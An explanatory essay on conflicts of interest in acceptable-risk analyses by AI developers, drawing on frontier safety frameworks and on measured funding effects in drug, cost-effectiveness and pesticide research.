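# Independence of Acceptable-Risk Research Funded or Produced by AI Developers

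## What is an acceptable-risk analysis, and why does it matter who pays for it?

An acceptable-risk analysis is an assessment of whether it is all right to take an estimated risk, given the benefits, the alternatives and who would be harmed. Regulators and companies have long made such analyses for aircraft, reactors, drugs and chemicals. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made them too. These companies consider the risk that an AI system will help someone build a biological weapon, help criminals carry out a large cyberattack, or escape human control.

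AI developers write, commission or fund much of the research on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and they have a stake in the answer. A company can sell a new model if the analysis finds it safe enough, but otherwise faces delay, more safeguards or a cancelled product. The people who would share in any harm mostly see the conclusion and whatever reasoning the company chooses to publish.

### The estimate and the judgement

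A risk estimate states how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It may be very uncertain, but it is a factual claim that better evidence can show to be wrong. Whether the risk is worth taking is a separate question that depends on how much the benefits count, what the other options are, and whether the people exposed are the ones who gain. Risk managers keep the two apart. In the standards surveyed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), "risk analysis" works out consequences and likelihood, and "risk evaluation" compares the result with criteria that the organisation set beforehand. Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a company, regulator or society says it will accept.

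Civil aviation has an unusually explicit standard for acceptable risk. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells aircraft makers how they can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a failure that may kill or seriously injure a few people, and about once in a billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft.

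The last figure has a traceable history. In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That left one per ten million hours for all such faults together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them:

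(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

So the limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, and the FAA warns that it is not a target for accident rates. Meeting the limit is also not enough, because generally no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is. A low calculated probability does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that the failure can happen.

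Most of this derivation is estimation, but in one step the authority chose to accept roughly the prevailing accident rate for a new aircraft, when it could have required a rate ten times lower. Because the limit is published, critics can challenge that choice separately from engineers' checks of a manufacturer's failure rates.

A numerical threshold is only one way to define acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists others: a risk may count as acceptable if it is as low as reasonably practicable, if the operator uses the best available technology, or if the people exposed have consented. Each option reflects an ethical viewpoint that its users rarely make explicit. Anyone who sets a threshold also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of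 these.

### Where AI developers make the judgement

An AI company makes this judgement mainly in a few large decisions, such as whether to start a big training run or release a model. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. The company accepts some such risk even if nobody writes the figure down.

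Companies explain these decisions in two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and most of the frameworks date from that promise. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its own models and whether those risks are low enough to proceed.

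Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final determination. If the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline such as competitors' systems, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it. Each report is an acceptable-risk analysis because it must explain whether the company believes that the benefits justify the risks, and why. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier AI company, just before its overall verdict.

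The verdicts are stated in words. In its second report, of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog rud.is. An outsider can't tell from either word alone what probability the company has in mind, or how much worse things would have to get before the company stopped.

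### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

AI companies' safety frameworks, which are meant to state what risks the companies will accept, received low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are not entirely due to the field being new.

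Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored below 10%. Several companies name a harm they want to prevent, but none pairs it with a probability or documents a process for choosing a tolerance. The table compares the wording that Stelling and colleagues found with two regulators' limits. Koessler and colleagues are the source for the nuclear limit.

| Who | Harm | Highest acceptable probability |
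|---|---|---|
| FAA | One type of catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems | About one in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below one in a million |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None stated |
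| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | None stated |

The scores should be read with some care. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company ranked third. The criteria also follow a scheme that SaferAI had proposed. The researchers scored only published text, so a company with careful practices but a terse document gets a low score. They also scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Still, the absence of probabilities does not depend on how the criteria were weighted, and readers can check for it in the documents.

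### Capability thresholds in place of a tolerance

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company calls for particular safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these systems, the company promises protections that include automatic filters to block dangerous exchanges.

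Evaluators can test what a model is able to do, but estimates of the resulting risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds for now, and that they derive those thresholds from a stated limit on risk. A company would first say how much risk is too much. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm, find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and put the threshold there.

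A company that skips the first step still has a tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a relationship in which any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model at the threshold would raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by one percentage point without safeguards, and that the company's filters stop nine attempts in ten. By releasing the model, the company accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year, even if nobody there calculated it. If the filters stopped 99 attempts in 100, it would be accepting 0.01 points. Campos and colleagues observe that developers thus set their tolerance through their choice of safeguards, in a form that most outsiders cannot interpret.

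The policies leave developers a lot of room to judge what risk is acceptable. The first version of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic concedes there that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

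Koessler and colleagues see arguments for and against publishing a numerical risk limit. A limit fixed in advance guards against motivated reasoning, because a company with a finished model cannot so easily decide that a slightly higher risk is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce an artificially low estimate, which shifts some of the temptation from deciding what risk is acceptable to estimating the risk. This is probably still an improvement, because another expert can test the assumptions behind an estimate if they can see the data.

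### Conflicts of interest and degrees of dependence

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money or career, could influence a professional judgement. The term describes a person's position and does not imply misconduct. A researcher with shares in an AI company has a conflict even if their analysis is entirely fair.

A funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. Researchers can detect it only by comparing many studies on similar questions, grouped by who paid for them. For example, if 80 of 100 sponsored studies favour a product and only 50 of 100 others do, there is a funding effect. Researchers can't tell from these counts alone whether the sponsors biased the studies or only funded ones that were already likely to favour the product.

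Funding is only one way a developer can influence a study. Its influence is strongest over in-house work, where it employs the researchers, controls their data, decides whether to publish, and may pay them partly in shares. In commissioned work, an outside body answers a question the developer has chosen. For example, Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual third-party review of whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether the risk verdicts are sound.

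A grant usually gives the researcher more freedom. The developer chooses whom to fund and perhaps the subject, but the researcher chooses the methods and publishes the results. The hope of a second grant may still influence the work. Donations from a developer's staff or investors are further removed from the company, which signs nothing and may not know of the gift. However, the donor's wealth may depend on the company's value, and the recipient may know this.

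An evaluator can rely on a developer for access or computing power without any payment between them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers AI systems automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its verdict of very low risk. METR relied partly on non-public material from Anthropic, so an evaluator can evidently use a company's evidence and still contradict it in public. One case does not show how often that happens, and a company that dislikes such reviews can withhold the material next time. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

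These arrangements are not ranked from most to least biased, because a small research group that would close without a developer's free computing power may have more to fear from an unwelcome finding than a salaried employee with other job offers. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers partly address this kind of dependence. They bar financial interests in the company and close personal ties to its staff, and advise against teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, "entirely" means that an evaluator that earned two-thirds of its income from AI companies could still qualify.

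### The case for research by developers

Developers hold the models, the usage records and much of the expertise, so some questions can be answered only by them. According to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August report discusses an internal system, "Model 2", that the company has no current plans to release. Outsiders can study such a system only if the company gives them access. In the same report, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in capability.

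Developers also sometimes publish information that hurts them. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company then downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. An outside researcher without Anthropic's internal records would have had little chance of finding the gap, though Anthropic had those records and still overlooked it when it gave the February verdict.

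Aviation is a precedent for involving the manufacturer in risk analysis. An aircraft maker identifies how its systems can fail, calculates the probabilities, justifies its assumptions and data, and submits the analysis. But the FAA sets the limit and decides whether the design complies. At an AI company, the same organisation estimates the risk, decides how much is too much, and rules on the result. OpenAI writes in its framework, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks."

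## How much does sponsorship change the findings of drug research?

Researchers have measured the funding effect in drug research since the mid-1990s. Drug trials are well suited to this because most trial reports name the funder, and many trials test the same kinds of drug in similar ways. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo counts hundreds of studies of the effect, which together compare many thousands of trials.

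### The average gap

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways, and pooled the results that were in compatible forms.

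Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval for the risk ratio 1.17 to 1.37). If half of other studies found that it worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, or 67% against the same baseline of half.

The evidence on harms is much weaker. The reviewers could pool only four papers, which gave a ratio of 1.37 with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore report reassuring safety results anywhere from about a third less often to nearly three times as often as other studies. The reviewers rated the quality of this evidence as very low, compared with moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. So the review is good evidence that sponsors' trials overstate a drug's benefits, but it shows very little about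 whether they understate its risks.

*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), an earlier review of 30 studies, found a larger gap. Its odds ratio of 4.05 means that if half of the studies with other funding favoured the sponsor's drug, 80% of sponsored studies would. That review and the 2017 Cochrane review drew on different sets of papers, so the fall from 80% to 64% doesn't show that sponsored research has improved. Cochrane has not replaced the 2017 version, whose search ended in 2015, so the pooled figures mostly describe older trials.

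### High marks on the quality checks

Cochrane's reviewers assess each trial's "risk of bias" with a standard list of questions, which could show whether companies run their trials badly. The reviewers check whether chance alone decided which patients got the drug, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was taking what, whether many patients dropped out, and whether any planned outcomes went unreported.

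Sponsored and other studies did about equally well on most of these checks. Sponsored studies did better (a ratio of 1.25) on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff unaware of who gets which treatment. Someone who relied on the checklist would therefore trust sponsored trials slightly more than others. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks cannot explain the industry bias.

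Some of the bias enters when authors write their conclusions. In the Cochrane review, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched the studies' own results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies did. At that ratio, if conclusions matched results in 90 out of 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones.

Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, in *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, found a similar pattern among systematic reviews, in which researchers gather and weigh all the trials on a question. They drew on nine earlier studies covering 983 reviews of drug research. Reviewers with and without financial conflicts reported similar effect sizes and found statistically favourable results about equally often. But those with conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often, a difference that readers would miss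 if they checked only the numbers in the reviews. The size of the difference is uncertain (the ratio was 1.96, with an interval from 1.23 to 3.13).

### The same drugs under different sponsors

The average gap may not be due to bias if companies pay mainly for trials of drugs that work. One way to test this is to compare trials of the same drugs with different sponsors.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared two newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia. The researchers masked the drugs' names and doses, and two doctors who did not know the sponsors rated which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts the favoured drug was the sponsor's. Trials of the same two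 drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. Both conclusions can't be true in general, so at least some were wrong or applied only to the conditions that the sponsor had chosen.

Two of the researchers then read the full reports for choices that could have helped the sponsor:

- **Dose.** By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, with more side effects and no added benefit above that. In its manufacturer's own trials patients took 2 to 6 mg. Competitors consistently used higher doses, in some trials up to 12 mg. Several trials also capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg.
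- **Patients.** Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when newer drugs entered trials against it. Few reports stated that the trial had excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help.
- **The margin for a tie.** Some trials aimed to show only that the sponsor's drug was not much worse than its rival. In two of them, the sponsor's drug could qualify with little more than 60% of the rival's effect.
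- **Reporting.** Authors often gave results that favoured the sponsor in detail and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out.

Each of these choices has a reasonable defence. A dose range, for example, may come from the manufacturer's package insert. Heres and colleagues call most of the problems subtle, see no attempt to mislead, and stress that they cannot prove any of these choices changed a result. They also note that the sponsored trials were often better run than the independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

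Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured the effect by applying the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Effexor's maker, Wyeth, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of those trials, but in only one of three with other funding.

In placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine with a paroxetine sponsor, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% of those on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials comparing the two, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The 14-point difference between these advantages is the estimated effect of sponsorship for that pair. Across all the pairs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial than when it was tested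 against the same alternative without that involvement.

Oostrom confirms that companies fund more effective drugs and also test them against weaker competitors. Both habits widen the simple gap between sponsored and other trials, but neither can affect Oostrom's estimate, which compares trials of the same pair of drugs. Timing could also explain the difference, if companies test a drug early, when lucky results have just helped it win approval, and independent researchers test it later, when luck has evened out. Adjusting for the time since approval cut the estimate by only about a sixth. However, the result comes mainly from antidepressants. Oostrom's sample of antipsychotic trials was too small to show a clear effect either way, so it doesn't confirm the pattern that Heres and colleagues found.

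### Trials that never reached a journal

Antidepressants are also the best-documented case of selective publication, in which authors or sponsors publish the results that suit them and withhold or delay the rest. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. Researchers can therefore use the agency's files as a full list of trials to check against the journals.

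Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full set did.

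In this case the companies did not need to falsify anything, and a careful reader of any of the 37 positive papers would have found nothing wrong with it. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether authors and sponsors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs by their count. Published results exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. The improvement was uneven. The FDA had two positive and five negative trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, and only the positive ones were published.

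Oostrom's data suggest that selective publication also accounts for most of the sponsorship effect. Trials that made a sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, while favorable results made much less difference for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Oostrom checked 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010, and had results for only 23% of them. If the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that have come to light, adding them would shrink the sponsorship effect by 50% to 90%. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it depends on a strong assumption. The sponsorship effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require registration, although other rules and habits changed in the same years.

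Trial design seems to matter less. Oostrom compared doses, trial length, and the number, age, sex and initial illness of the patients, and found that these explained about 4% of the effect. This seems at odds with the list of design choices that Heres and colleagues drew up. But the margin of error runs from below zero to 45%, and Oostrom had no data on subtler choices, such as whether patients had already failed on the rival drug. Missing trials seem to explain more of the gap than slanted designs do, at least for antidepressants, but nobody has ruled out an effect of design.

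### Is the drug worth its price?

After clinical trials estimate a drug's benefit, health systems use cost-effectiveness analyses to decide whether that benefit justifies the cost. These analyses are the closest thing in medicine to an acceptable-risk analysis, because the analyst weighs gains against losses, often over many years and with limited data, and compares the result with a limit.

The usual unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health or a longer period in poorer health. The analyst divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings:

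cost per QALY = (cost of new treatment − cost of old) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with old)

A treatment counts as good value if its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is below a threshold, such as $50,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug costs $30,000 more than the old treatment and adds half a QALY. It then costs $60,000 per QALY and misses the threshold. If the analyst instead assumes that the benefit lasts longer after the trial ends, so that the gain is 0.75 QALYs, the cost falls to $40,000 per QALY and the drug meets the threshold. The trial data are the same in both cases, and the longer benefit may be the better assumption.

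*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) covers 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses, nearly all those published in English-language medical journals since 1976 with a usable cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Companies sponsored 2,437 of them. The middle row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the two shares that Xie and Zhou report.

| Result of the analysis | Industry-sponsored | Other |
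|---|---|---|
| Below $50,000 per QALY, or cheaper and better than the alternative | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| From $50,000 to $150,000 per QALY | 14.6% | 15.4% |
| Above $150,000 per QALY, or dearer and worse than the alternative | 7.3% | 19.2% |

Xie and Zhou then adjusted for the disease, region, year, type of treatment and method. The odds of a favourable result, meaning the number of favourable results for each unfavourable one, were 2.06 times as high for sponsored analyses at a threshold of $50,000, 2.95 times as high at $100,000 and 3.34 times as high at $150,000. When a treatment was both more effective and more expensive than the alternative, as was typical, the cost per QALY was 33% lower in sponsored analyses, the same size as the change in the invented example above.

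The gap appeared mainly in analyses based on models, which use inputs from many sources to project costs and benefits years ahead. Xie and Zhou found no significant difference between sponsors among studies that calculated costs and benefits from the records of patients in a trial. They point to earlier evidence that sponsored analysts tend to choose inputs that favour the product. A model involves many such choices, and analysts can cite a published study to support most of them.

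This contrast would be more convincing if the groups were of similar size. About nine in ten of the analyses were model-based, according to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique of such models, so a real difference among the few trial-based ones could easily have gone unnoticed. But the finding fits what one would expect, and it matters for AI because nobody has trial data on how often a new AI model will help someone make a biological weapon. An analysis of that risk has to rest on modelling and expert judgement.

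Here too, selecting analyses with higher quality scores did not remove the gap in findings between sponsored and other analyses. The registry that Xie and Zhou used grades each analysis from 0 to 7 on its methods and reporting. Sponsored analyses scored above 5 more often, and the gap in findings was significant among analyses that scored above 3.

Most of the gap in favourable verdicts between sponsored and independent analyses could come from analyses that companies never published or commissioned, without any bias in the models that did appear. As a rough check, removing 13 of every 100 independent analyses, all from the bottom row of the table, would leave about 75% of the rest below $50,000, close to the 78% among sponsored analyses. Xie and Zhou suspect publication bias because about 70% of all published results are below $50,000, and they report that this bias has grown worse among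 sponsored studies.

Some of the difference may be harmless. Xie and Zhou, unlike Oostrom, did not compare analyses of the same drug, and their registry did not record whether each analyst had chosen a fair alternative for comparison. Almost three-quarters of sponsored analyses were about drugs, compared with just over a third of the others, though the adjustment should account for this. A company can also set its price to meet the threshold, in which case the favourable finding is accurate and the patient gets a cheaper drug.

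These explanations fit the research on statins, the common cholesterol drugs, less well. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every company-sponsored analysis found that the sponsor's statin was good value, including against competing statins. This resembles the pattern in the antipsychotic trials, and pricing alone does not easily explain why each company's analyses favored its own drug.

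The evidence from drug research both supports and weakens the case for setting numerical risk thresholds for AI developers. Koessler and colleagues worried that a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates, and drug makers have long worked with known limits and reported low figures. But because the limit and the unit of measurement are both public, Xie and Zhou could compare thousands of analyses and measure the difference associated with sponsorship, which nobody could do with verdicts such as "low" and "very low".

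### Should funding itself count as a bias?

Cochrane's methodologists disagreed in 2013 about what to do with this evidence. Lisa Bero, who later co-wrote the 2017 review, wanted reviewers to record funding as a standard item on the risk-of-bias checklist, next to randomisation and blinding. Bero argued that funding is a bias by definition because it systematically shifts results in one direction, and that this shift is well documented. On this view, opponents have to assume that reviewers can identify and measure every way a sponsor influences a study. When the review came out, Bero told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was still "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

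In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) agreed that conflicts of interest in medical research are a huge problem and that reviewers handled them badly, but argued that the tool was the wrong place to deal with them. Skilled professionals run company trials to detailed written procedures, and there is little evidence that their methods are worse or that they commit fraud more often. The main problems are unreported trials and outcomes and the choice of what to compare a drug with. If a company publishes five trials with favourable results and withholds five with unfavourable ones, the published results may all be correct. The error arises when somebody averages them, so Sterne would assess bias at that stage.

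Sterne's main example is the painkiller Vioxx. In 2000, a Merck-funded trial compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach problems but about five times the risk of a heart attack. The authors, who all worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, wrote that the result fitted the theory that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it. As Sterne put it, the results "were staring the scientific community in the face". Readers who discounted the 2000 trial because of its funding might have dismissed the heart attack figures, which should have alarmed them.

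The example also supports Bero's case. The article's interpretation favored the sponsor, and its alarming heart attack figures still understated the risk. In December 2005 the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the trial, reported that the article had left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx. A warning about the funding would have given readers good reason to doubt both the interpretation and the count. But a single mark for the whole trial cannot show in which direction it is likely to be wrong. A reviewer could instead treat the harms reported in a sponsored study as a probable minimum and be even more suspicious of its conclusions. The weaker agreement between results and conclusions that the Cochrane review found also supports this approach.

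Part of the gap has legitimate causes, which count against a blanket penalty. Companies back promising drugs, as Oostrom confirmed. Their trials are often larger than independent ones, so they are more likely to detect a real benefit. A sponsor's drug may also simply be better. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which combined 78 studies, found that olanzapine outperformed risperidone and quetiapine, so olanzapine's maker was probably right about some of its victories. But a larger trial doesn't make a true effect bigger, and neither trial size nor good judgement about which drugs to back can explain why the same drug's advantage over the same rival is half again as large when its maker is involved.

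Sterne's side has prevailed so far. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists five categories in the revised checklist, and funding is not one of them. Cochrane is stricter with its own authors and bars industry support for its reviews, according to *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*.

Sterne's alternative is to search trial registries, study protocols and regulators' files for missing results, and to compare all the candidate drugs at once so that no sponsor can choose which drugs its own is compared with. This is the better method where those records exist. Turner and colleagues could use it to measure how much the journals exaggerated the effect of each antidepressant, whereas doctors would have learned only to be wary from a label such as "high risk of bias". But the method depends on a regulator that can demand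 every result, favourable or not, and without one the funder's name may be a reader's only clue to bias.

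## What happened when chemical makers judged the safety of their own products?

Research on chemicals focuses on harm, whereas drug trials mostly measure benefits and so leave it unclear whether sponsors understate harms. A company that wants to sell a pesticide pays for many of the safety tests, and regulators use the results to decide how much of it people may eat, drink or breathe.

### Bisphenol A, counted by funder

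Bisphenol A is an ingredient of hard plastics and can linings that imitates the hormone oestrogen. By the end of 2004, 94 of the 115 published animal studies of low doses had reported significant effects, according to vom Saal and Hughes (2005) in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*. Their breakdown by funder, quoted by the public health blog Effect Measure (2005), shows effects in 94 of 104 government-funded studies and none of the 11 industry-funded studies.

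Low doses mattered because the official safe dose was an extrapolation. In the experiments behind it, even the lowest dose, 50 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, had harmed the animals. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided that dose by a safety factor of 1,000:

50 mg ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 mg per kilogram per day

The size of the safety factor is a judgement about how much margin is enough. Vom Saal and Welshons (2006), in *Large effects from small exposures. II*, write that no experiment tested whether the resulting dose was harmless until their own group ran one in 1997. By the 2005 count, 31 publications had reported effects below that dose. The American Plastics Council had paid the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis for a review, in which the center covered 19 studies and judged the evidence for low-dose effects very weak. Vom Saal and Hughes (2006), in *Bisphenol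 A*, complained that the review came out two and a half years after it was written.

A gap between 90% and zero is far too wide to be chance, but the two groups of studies differed in more than their funding. Many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogens. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) reports that the strain reacts to the oestrogen in contraceptive pills only at more than 100 times the dose that women take. Two industry-funded studies did include a positive control, a group of animals given a drug already known to have the effect. The drug had no effect either, which normally means the experiment has failed. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program later rejected both studies as unusable.

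Funding could therefore have influenced the results through the choice of rat, although a laboratory may also pick a strain out of habit. The purpose of the research is a better alternative to the funding explanation. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* calls it "naive" to attribute the gap to money. Company studies follow standard protocols that regulators require, while university groups explore new mechanisms, usually with few animals. Small exploratory experiments produce more chance findings, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the 90% may be inflated too.

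*Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* describes CLARITY-BPA, a later US government programme in which government scientists and independent academics worked on the same question. The government's standard-protocol study found few effects at low doses, whereas several of the academic groups reported some. Public money paid for both, so differences in methods and interpretation can produce at least part of the gap without a company's involvement.

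The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) based its 2007 and 2015 limits for bisphenol A on two industry-funded rodent studies by the toxicologist Rochelle Tyl. In its 2023 reassessment, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, it cut the tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute disputes the new figure and prefers a much higher one.

### Atrazine and glyphosate

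The evidence on atrazine, a weedkiller that sometimes gets into drinking water, is weaker. A systematic review of animal studies on its reproductive and developmental effects found 35 that had a known funder and tested concentrations like those in the environment. Two of the 11 industry-sponsored studies concluded that atrazine was harmful, compared with 12 of the other 24. If sponsorship made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 14 (p = 0.07). The evidence is weaker still for statistically significant harm, which one of the 11 industry-sponsored studies and eight of the other 24 found (p = 0.13). Half of the independent studies concluded that atrazine was harmful but only a third found statistically significant harm, so researchers without industry funding may also go further than their data. As in the drug trials, the two groups of studies did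 equally well on the usual checks for bias.

The gap was wider in tests of whether atrazine causes mutations. *Credibility of Scientists* (Sass, 2006) recounts an analysis by EPA scientists and others, which found that all the studies manufacturers had submitted to the EPA were negative, while more than a dozen published studies were not. Sass worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. The companies may not account for the whole difference, because academics who find no mutations have less reason to publish.

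Glyphosate, the active ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, shows the same pattern. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* reports that regulators in the United States and Europe relied mostly on company tests for genetic damage in their latest round of approvals, and that about 1% of those tests were positive. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, reported in 2019 that about 70% of the mostly published tests considered by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) were positive. In 2015 the EPA called glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", while IARC called it "probably carcinogenic".

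Part of that difference comes from what the researchers tested. Companies mostly test pure glyphosate, while many published experiments use Roundup, which contains other ingredients. *Genotoxic activity of glyphosate and co-formulants in glyphosate-based herbicides* cites experiments in which Roundup damaged DNA in eels and in mouse liver cells. The companies' choice is defensible because regulators approve active ingredients. But farm workers spray the whole product, so finding no harm from glyphosate alone doesn't fully answer whether the product is safe for them.

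IARC was more independent of the companies than the European assessors were, but it also saw less of the data. For animal studies of cancer, IARC used other agencies' summaries of industry research, whereas the assessors read the full company reports, according to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. The assessors judged the positive findings inconsistent and confined to very high doses.

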